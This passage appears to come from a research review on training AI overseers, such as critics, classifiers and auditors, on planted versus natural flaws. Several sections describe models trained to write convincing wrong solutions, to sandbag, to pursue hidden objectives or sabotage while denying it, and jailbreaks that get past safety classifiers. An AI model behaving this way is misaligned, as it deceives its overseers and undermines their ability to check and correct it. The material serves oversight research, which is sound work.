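CriticGPT's advantage over humans may have been smaller on natural bugs partly because the humans did better on them. All of the natural bugs in the test came from answers in which a person had already noticed a clear problem, so they were easier for people to find than the planted ones. The smaller advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that much of the critic's skill failed to transfer to natural bugs.

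For comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT for about as long as CriticGPT, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure caught more of the problems than this model, and a larger share of its objections were correct. Its training therefore improved its ability to find bugs that nobody had planted. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planted bugs, because CriticGPT had also practised writing critiques and the other model had not.

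The researchers came closer to isolating them by training critics only on programs that nobody had altered. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The evidence is limited, because GPT-4 did the scoring and the paper gives no figures. Most of CriticGPT's training data also came from altered programs, so unless the researchers replaced that data, the critics trained without it had less to learn from.

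McAleese and colleagues suspect that the planted bugs helped mainly by making the rankings more reliable, rather than by giving the critic difficult exercises. Contractors who did not know what was wrong with a program often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug to check the critiques against.

Without the search procedure, training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs, and it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of the standard version of ChatGPT, which had more training overall. A course for human overseers could have the same effect if its designers planted whatever errors were easiest to plant, since trainees would learn that other kinds rarely come up.

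#### Answers that a person had approved

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, people lowered the ratings of answers previously rated flawless by a similar amount only 6% of the time.

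This is encouraging, because the critic found natural flaws that a person had missed, in types of work it had hardly practised on. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, while the 6% covers flawless answers in general. The reviewers may also have been too easily persuaded. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes make mistakes after reading about an imaginary bug. In 76% of the cases where the critic objected, the rating did not fall substantially, so anyone relying on the critic alone would have rejected many good answers.

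People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They raised fewer imaginary or trivial objections than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than people working alone. These are again effects of assistance, and nobody tested whether the contractors became better reviewers after months of planting bugs and ranking critiques.

#### Traces of tampering and harder bugs

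A critic could have learned to recognise edited code instead of bugs. To look for obvious traces of editing, the researchers trained separate models to tell altered programs from sound ones. Small models did poorly and performance improved gradually with size, which suggests that no simple clue revealed the bugs. The researchers then took the 10% of programs that the largest of these models misjudged most confidently. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them, so they did not depend on the clues that model used.

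An early critic did not significantly help people judge harder code. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a competition problem. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts. CriticGPT was also trained on short programs whose bugs a reviewer could point to in one place, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would catch errors spread over several files.

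McAleese and colleagues saw the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation of their method. They proposed training models to plant the bugs, hoping they would look more like the mistakes models make on their own.

### A model that plants convincing errors

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They paired a large prover, which solved the problems, with a much smaller verifier, which estimated whether each solution was correct. In each round, the verifier first trained on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. The prover then trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced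 the verifier. In the next round, the verifier trained on the sneaky prover's most convincing errors.

The wrong solutions changed a great deal over the rounds. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade remained after a sale, rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated what two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75.

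In the main experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, people found its solutions harder and harder to check.

People's accuracy fell on the sneaky prover's solutions. Its errors seem to have become harder for people to spot too, even though it had trained only against the small verifier. This suggests that an AI checker could stand in for human trainees while a generator learns to plant flaws.

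However, the result comes from a pilot study with only ten people, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Everyone judged the early rounds first and the later ones over the following weeks, so their accuracy may have fallen because they were tired or bored, though any skill they gained would have raised it. GPT-4 rated the worst part of each solution as clearly wrong throughout but rated later solutions as sounder overall, which supports the idea that the flaws became subtler.

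The experiment did not train people to find errors. Contractors never learned whether their verdicts were right, and the researchers limited how long each person worked in the main experiment so that practice would not affect the results. Kirchner and colleagues instead suggest using the sneaky prover to plant flaws for AI critics, but its wrong solutions could work equally well in a course for people.

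#### When style gives the errors away

Most of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and most of the helpful prover's were right, so a verifier could do well by recognising each prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. To see whether this was possible, the researchers trained a very small model to tell the two provers apart. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last round.

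The artefact disappeared under one reward but not another. The reward that removed it penalised any solution the verifier rated unconvincing, whichever role the prover was playing. The other reward put correctness or incorrectness first, depending on the role. Under it, the two provers kept distinct styles throughout training, and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool. Competition with a checker can therefore remove an artefact, but a trainer who relies on it should measure whether the artefact is gone.

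The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out that other training settings would have worked with these sizes.

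### Critics that compete with a generator

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same competition to single steps of a mathematical solution. It started with two copies of a small language model. One became a generator that rewrites a correct step to include one of five common types of error. The other became a critic that judges whether a step is correct and explains why.

To confirm that an altered step was wrong, Chen and colleagues had the model that wrote the solution continue several times each from the original step and the altered one. They kept the pair only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. No one has to read the mathematics, but the test excludes real mistakes from which the model can recover. The critic earned a point for catching the error and lost one for missing it, and the generator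 was scored the opposite way. The critic also had to judge correct steps, so it would not have scored well by rejecting everything.

The researchers then tested the critic on errors that models had made in ordinary solutions and that people had labelled. These are natural flaws, and half of the steps in each test were sound, so the results can be converted into hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′. Two of the tests report the necessary figures:

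| Test | Critic | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before competing | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 |
| PRM800K | After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench | Before competing | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.26 |
| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.54 |

Sensitivity rose on both tests, and average accuracy on a third, ProcessBench, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. These gains are good evidence that practice on machine-planted flaws can make an AI overseer better at finding natural ones, at least in mathematics.

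After training, Chen and colleagues' critic caught fewer errors on DeltaBench because it had become more reluctant to flag anything. Its hit rate alone would have made the training look like a failure, but the critic had also become better at telling wrong steps from right ones, though it was still weak at this (d′ = 0.54). If someone lowered its threshold for flagging until it caught 64% of the errors again, it would probably raise false alarms on about 43% of the sound steps, compared with 54% before training. DeltaBench uses long chains of reasoning, and the critic had practised only on short ones.

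The planted flaws also did not replace human labels. Both models were first trained on PRM800K, a large collection of steps that people had marked as right or wrong. The competition improved a critic already trained on natural errors, and might have improved it less without that training.

Training on a contest between poorly matched opponents made the critic less accurate. After the first round, the generator fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time. Training on data from that contest lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because it learned patterns specific to a weak opponent. The researchers then paired the generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on data from this closer contest produced the final score of 77.7%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar decline in a detector that kept training against a generator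 that never changed.

The finished critic could also help other models solve problems by checking each step as they wrote it and prompting another attempt when it found a mistake. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 78% to 83%. A checker trained on human labels, which scored only finished solutions, brought the same model to 82.8%, so the result does not show a clear advantage for training on planted flaws.

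### Checking radiology reports

Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) used planted errors outside mathematics and code. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, they trained a checker on chest X-ray reports with errors planted by GPT-4. The data included 828 pairs of invented reports, one sound and one flawed, and 307 pairs made up of a real report and a version to which GPT-4 had added errors. Some errors confused left and right, so that a report described a possible problem in the right lung but placed it in the left lung in the summary. Others reversed a negation, misstated how a finding had changed over time, or imitated the mistakes of dictation software, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion".

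The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 on about four-fifths of the reports and tested it on the rest. The table also gives precision, the share of the checker's flags that were correct. Two medical reviewers had examined a sample of 198 planted errors, and the second column shows how many were of the intended type.

| Type of error | Planted as intended | Hit rate, before and after training | Precision, before and after training |
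|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 95% | 89% → 72% | 51% → 83% |
| Dictation | 83% | 17% → 76% | 73% → 91% |
| Negation | 63% | 59% → 69% | 80% → 87% |
| Change over time | 57% | 61% → 64% | 50% → 91% |

Training helped most with dictation errors, which the original model had rarely caught. For left-right confusions, training mainly reduced unjustified flags, and the checker caught fewer errors than before.

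The second column shows that a model asked to plant a flaw does not always produce it. About a fifth of the sampled errors did not match their labels. When GPT-4 failed to plant a negation error, it usually left the finding out of the summary instead of contradicting it. A checker trained on such labels will partly learn the generator's mistakes, and its test scores will partly measure agreement with them. The figure for changes over time is very uncertain because it comes from only 14 reports.

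Sun and colleagues then looked for natural errors. They ran the trained checker and GPT-4 on 55,339 hospital reports, and the two models agreed on an error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the 606. Both confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163. The difference may mean some errors were debatable.

The trained checker can therefore help find real mistakes among tens of thousands of reports. But the radiologists looked only at reports that the models had flagged, so nobody knows how many errors the models missed. A report counted only if GPT-4, which had not trained on the planted errors, also agreed. The researchers did not run the untrained version of Llama 3 on the hospital reports, so the test can't show how much the training contributed. They also warn that the checker may have fitted its training data too closely and that synthetic errors may be simpler than real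 ones.

### Planted errors in research papers

Several tests from 2026 use planted errors to measure how well general-purpose models review research. None of them trains a critic, but they show which flaws current models miss and where extra practice might help.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. To make the set harder, Litvak had to delete information from the papers as well as insert mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

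Litvak ran the papers through eleven systems between March and June 2026, including two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning did best and caught 71 of the errors. The weakest system, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. The BMJ's human reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in the papers they reviewed, but the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison.

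Different systems missed different errors. Together they caught 93, while running the same model three times found nothing new. An organisation would probably catch more errors by adding a second kind of model than by rerunning the first. The same applies to planting flaws. A generator trained against one checker will learn which flaws that checker misses, so using several different checkers should lead it to produce a wider range of flaws.

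All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with the information about preregistration, the practice of publishing a plan before collecting data. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because researchers who measure many things and report only a few can make chance results look meaningful. Every remaining sentence might be true, so the reviewer has to know what should have been there. Litvak points to *AbsenceBench*, a test in which models did badly at identifying text deleted from a document, even when they could compare it with the original.

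Omissions would be easy to plant, since a generator only has to delete a sentence. Including them in training would also be useful, because a critic that sees few of them may learn to ignore them, as CriticGPT did with other rare errors. Confirming that a deletion matters is harder, because it depends on what experts in the field expect a paper to contain.

The scores count only the planted errors that each system caught. GPT-5.5 caught 71 but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and systems that commented more tended to catch more. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers had their own flaws, but nobody checked. An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak verified only some of these decisions. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in ordinary psychology papers. A separate study by Nguyen and colleagues, which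 Litvak cites, found a similar rate in other fields, with the best system catching 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

#### Choosing the sounder experiment

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment before anyone runs it. They took experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers, wrote each one up as a proposal, and had a model make a small edit that undermined the experiment. For example, the edit might give one method more tuning than its rival or allow a system access to data reserved for testing. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of them. Automatic checks removed pairs of original and altered proposals if odd wording or other traces revealed which one was altered.

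Models saw each pair twice, once in each order, and had to choose the sounder version. They received credit only if they were right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored about the same, but it declined to answer 7.8% of the questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those. Reviews by people with graduate training in the field suggest that about 86% of the 1,858 pairs contained a real and consequential flaw, so even a perfect reviewer might score only about 90%. The researchers had also removed the pairs that several models found easy, which lowered every model's score.

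The order of the two versions influenced many answers. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. When it was right in just one order, its explanation correctly named the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it had evidently usually recognised the flaw in that order.

Models often accepted a flawed design because it was more detailed, followed common practice or openly disclosed the questionable step. In one case, a model noticed that the captions in an experiment leaked information about the right answers, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. These errors are failures of judgement more than of detection, so rewarding a critic only for mentioning the flaw would give it no incentive to correct them.

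On a harder subset, models did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers named the type of flaw. Human code reviewers also did better when Braz and colleagues told them to look for security problems, so trials of trained critics need to give untrained critics the same instructions.

Comparing two versions is also easier than judging one alone. When models scored each proposal separately, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it was given both versions. The best model at this, Opus 5, scored the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Critics trained on pairs, like people trained that way, would probably need practice with single items too.

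Ebadian and colleagues ask developers not to train models on the benchmark, because the models might only learn to recognise traces of the editing.

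## Red-team data as training material

Red-team data are examples gathered by people or AI models trying to make a system fail. When the system is an AI overseer, such as a filter that blocks dangerous content, the attackers look for items it should flag but doesn't. Like the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT, they are meant to keep only the flaws that the current checker misses.

Developers usually collect such data in a loop. Attackers find items that the checker passes, and other people confirm that it should have flagged them. The developers add the confirmed failures to the training data, retrain the checker and have the attackers try again. If the checker has improved, the attackers should take longer to find the next failure, so developers can also use that time to measure progress.

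### A classifier for violent stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this loop on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). One language model continued short stories, and a second, the classifier, had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts.

Contractors then rewrote excerpts until the classifier's estimated chance of an injury fell below 5%, and submitted the ones they thought still described an injury. A language model paraphrased the successful attacks to produce more. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. They kept the amount of training data constant by removing one ordinary excerpt for each attack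 they added.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final version. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier was harder to fool, but a patient attacker could still do it within an hour.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new excerpts that were not written to deceive them, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had not worsened performance on ordinary inputs. But this test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the original classifier had missed only two injuries.

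Misses were so rare mainly because the researchers set the cut-off extremely low, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. This was workable because the story model proposed another sentence after each rejection, but it would be unacceptable for a code reviewer to reject a quarter of all sound work.

The attacks also covered only some of the classifier's possible errors. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the later versions. When the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries that the classifier still passed. The contents of a training set gathered this way depend on who attacks, what they are paid for and which tricks they discover.

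### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers have used the same loop to build large collections of language data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, people wrote examples to fool the current model, and these examples helped to train a stronger model for the next round. The test sets contained only examples that the model got wrong and other people verified, while the training set also included examples the model got right.

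This worked well for testing. *Dynabench* (2021) notes that the language model GPT-3, when given a few examples, scored barely above chance on the collection. The paper proposes continuing such rounds indefinitely so that tests do not become too easy. But examples that make a test hard aren't necessarily good training material.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues examined this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They showed the 741 participants short passages from Wikipedia and asked for five questions about each. Some participants simply wrote questions, while others earned a bonus for every question that a particular model, such as BERT, answered wrongly.

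The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. They made two training sets from the questions aimed at BERT, one containing only those that had fooled it and one chosen at random from all the attempts. The table shows how often another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after each kind of training.

| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained only on successful attempts |
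|---|---|---|---|
| Older set written to fool a RoBERTa model | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, also collected adversarially | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| News articles | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Trivia | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| Biomedicine | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool one model helped it answer other questions of that kind, including some written to fool different models. For most other material, training on ordinary questions worked better. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside test sets after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool a model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points on 6 of them.

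The bonus seems to have narrowed what people wrote about. In two samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that had fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. A model trained on their successes would get less practice with dates. This may be why the random sample, which kept the failed attempts, usually gave better results than the successes alone. Some successes may also have been bad questions, which a model can fail because the expected answer is wrong.

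Adding the questions to a larger set of existing ones reduced the disadvantage but did not always remove it. As another remedy, Kaushik and colleagues suggest having people edit existing questions until the model fails, instead of inventing new ones. This resembles planting a flaw in sound work and should preserve more of the original material's variety. The experiment used models that are small by current standards and tested question answering, not error detection, so the size of the effect may differ for overseers. The mechanism should still apply wherever trainers keep only the flaws that one checker misses.

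### Safety classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

AI developers now use red-team data to protect widely used models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, for example to obtain information useful for making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block jailbreaks of its model Claude.

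The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. Language models then produced harmful and harmless examples of each category, varied their wording and language, and generated new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The training data also included harmless requests from contractors. When the rules change, the developer can generate a new training set without waiting for people to attack the system again.

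With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of attacks kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people who could earn up to $15,000. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version.

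In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing still uncovered two broad types of attack that the classifiers missed. Part of the problem was that one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer, so each half of a harmful exchange could look harmless on its own. The researchers replaced them with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and gave it no special training for this role. Some oversight failures therefore call for showing the overseer more of the work, since more practice on the same fragments might achieve little.

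The final system first checks Claude's internal activity with a classifier that uses very little compute, then sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious failures found | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
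| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

The results suggest progress, but the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the earlier design, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious failures on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers and their incentives also differed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools to break an intermediate version that had withstood the programme's attackers.

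The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the earlier design. The refusal rates count all refused requests, some of which may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rates could be slightly lower.

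#### Two corrections to one model's filters

A quick correction can increase false alarms, as Anthropic later found with its model Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier, trained to block the behaviour in the report, stopped that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company did not say how much more often, or whether the classifier had become better at catching other attacks, so the change may have been partly a shift in the response criterion.

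Two months later, Anthropic made the opposite correction to the biology filter. It had released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the updated filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Better examples of harmless requests probably helped the classifier distinguish them from harmful ones. But Anthropic also chose to permit more, and it didn't publish detection rates from before and after the change, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much sensitivity improved.

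### How far protection extends

Training a checker on one attack usually makes it better at catching similar attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the protection also held against a stronger version of the attack that the models had trained on. Protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack is less reliable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against attacks that make small changes to a text did not reliably protect models against attacks that insert new content. Training against inserted content usually gave less protection against small changes.

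*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this difference by comparing a spam filter trained on only a few types of attack with one trained on all of them. On unfamiliar attacks from the same family, the first filter was at most 2.3 percentage points worse, and on two of these it was slightly better. It was 4.0 points worse on an attack with a different structure, and 19.8 points worse on one that worked in an entirely different way. Similarly, practice helped airport screeners find new objects that resembled the ones they had practised on.

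Ordinary tests can hide this weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996, close to perfect. When Fomin left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the classifier on it, the area fell to 0.912. Fomin built such classifiers on four language models, and the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points for each.

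Much of the gap seems to come from artefacts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the answer right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues' theory suggests the same test for planted flaws. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features depended on particular datasets. Neither adversarial training nor several other standard remedies closed the gap.

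The drop can be much larger for finished products. Young (2025) tested ten publicly available safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The classifier with the best overall score judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Another classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some classifiers had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, and there were few of them, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

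The effect of this narrowness depends on which flaws the checker will face. Suppose training raises the hit rate on familiar kinds of flaw from 50% to 90% but lowers it on all other kinds from 50% to 45%. The checker will catch more flaws overall as long as the familiar kinds make up more than one-ninth of the total. A published jailbreak can easily exceed that share because many people will copy it. But attackers who find it blocked will try something else, so its share will shrink and the developers will need new data.

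Most flaws in ordinary work don't come from anyone trying to defeat the overseer, and the kinds that fool the overseer today may be a small part of them. Red-team data are therefore best used to supplement varied flaws and sound work. They should be more valuable for checking a model trained on human approval, because that training also favours errors that escape notice. In either case, a trainer can measure how narrow the overseer's skill is by leaving a whole family of flaws out of training and testing the overseer on it.

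### Practice audits and the people who take part

Red-teaming might also train the people who do it. An attacker has to learn what a checker overlooks in order to fool it, and that knowledge could help a reviewer. The trials in which radiology residents and players of *Bad News* produced deceptive material themselves gave mixed results. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long their contractors took to defeat each classifier, which does not show whether writing attacks made them better at judging stories.

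Auditing games come closer to the work of an overseer. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so.

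A game with a single model can't measure the effect of practice, because that requires a second audit and, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, human auditors who repeat a game already know the answer. Auditors also vary in skill, so comparing new auditors with experienced ones would require many of both.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two games in which a team of auditors looked for models that sandbagged, or hid their abilities during a test. An attacking team trained five models for each game, two of which sandbagged. The three or four auditors first spent 40 person-hours on a trial game with simple models, in which they missed one of the two sandbaggers. They learned their results before the final game.

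In the final game, the auditors judged only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. The practice may still have helped, because the attackers had made only a token effort in the trial game but tried hard to win the final one. They gave innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that looked like signs of sandbagging. The trial game had apparently not prepared the auditors for innocent models that seemed suspicious.

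The auditors were then allowed to train the models, which can reveal abilities that a model is hiding. After another 80 person-hours, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they were still right about only two of the five. Calling every model a sandbagger would have scored the same. The auditors had received no feedback since their first attempt, so the gain probably came from the new method and the extra time. Taylor and colleagues note that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

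Later audits rely more on AI. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. The auditor was an AI agent, which can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures measure how much tools help an AI auditor, so they cannot show how people respond to practice. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and every model had something to find, so the test did not penalise unfounded suspicion.

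In 2026, Anthropic ran a blind game with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. A human auditor worked with an automated one. Including innocent models can reveal false accusations, but the game tests the pair, so the person's own skill would have to be measured separately.

The *AuditBench* models could be used to test whether practice improves human auditing. One group of auditors would practise on models with half of the planted behaviours and be told the answers, while another spent the same time reading about auditing methods. Both groups would then audit models with the remaining behaviours, mixed with innocent models. The method of planting the behaviours would also have to differ between practice and test. With the best tool, the AI agent succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions.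 The same tool gave little advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. People who practised only on the first kind might learn to find traces of the planting method, and do no better with a model that had developed a fault by itself.

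## Direct comparisons of planted and natural flaws

Researchers can measure transfer from planted to natural flaws by giving the same checker both kinds and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Nearly all of these comparisons involve AI checkers, and in most of them the planted flaws were easier to find.

### Replacing planted bugs with real ones

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* trained a model to recognise Python functions that use the wrong variable. A program had inserted the training bugs at random. The model was nearly perfect on new functions with bugs inserted the same way, but its hit rate was 56 percentage points lower on bugs that programmers had made and later fixed.

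Precision fell by only 7 points, but that test contained as many buggy functions as sound ones. When the researchers added enough sound code to imitate a real project, only 3% of the flags were correct. The rarity of bugs explains why most flags were false alarms, but not why the model missed so many more bugs, since the hit rate depends only on the buggy functions.

The researchers then added natural bugs to the training. The table shows the results for wrong operators, such as `+` instead of `-`, on a test with 491 natural bugs and about 41,000 sound functions. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

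| Training material | Hit rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 49% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Natural bugs only | 26% | 48% | 2.1 |
| Planted and natural bugs mixed together | 42% | 13% | 1.6 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic prevalence | 6% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Planted bugs, then natural bugs at a realistic prevalence | 44% | 52% | 2.4 |

Planted bugs worked best as preparation for training on natural ones. The best detector trained on about 151,000 planted bugs and then on 872 natural ones, and it outperformed a detector trained only on the natural bugs. Mixing the two kinds together lost the benefit, probably because planted bugs outnumbered natural ones by more than 170 to one. A second round of planted bugs at a realistic prevalence mostly made the detector less likely to flag anything. Small differences in d′ mean little when false alarms are this rare, but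 the rise from 1.6 to 2.4 is large.

For wrong-variable bugs, the two-stage training raised d′ from about 1.2 to 2.3. Training on the 626 natural bugs alone produced a detector that flagged no functions as buggy.

Compared with training on random bugs, training on bugs from BugLab's adaptive generator made the detector flag more code as buggy but did not make it better at telling buggy code from sound code, as with Course A in the worked example. The hit rate on natural wrong-variable bugs rose from 36% to 51%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, from about 15% to 24%, and d′ stayed at about 0.7.

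### Inserted errors that match the model's own

Random bugs are crude. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took unusual care to plant more realistic errors and still found a large gap between planted and natural ones. They trained three small language models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct mistakes in their own reasoning while multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step.

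The researchers chose the multiplication errors by studying the mistakes that such models make. Many of the errors they inserted were mistakes in carrying a digit. In one example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252, and the altered step gives 106,252. The training text then continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. One in five training solutions contained one to four such errors. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but the training did not reward them for producing the error.

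The researchers trained a second version of each model on correct solutions only and collected the mistakes it made. They cut off each faulty solution right after its first error and had the error-trained version continue. A mistake counted as recognised only if the model announced it in the very next step. The paper gives these rates for three of the six combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Model's own errors recognised |
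|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognition also fell steeply in the other three. Strictly speaking, the "own" errors came from the version trained on correct solutions, but both versions started from the same model.

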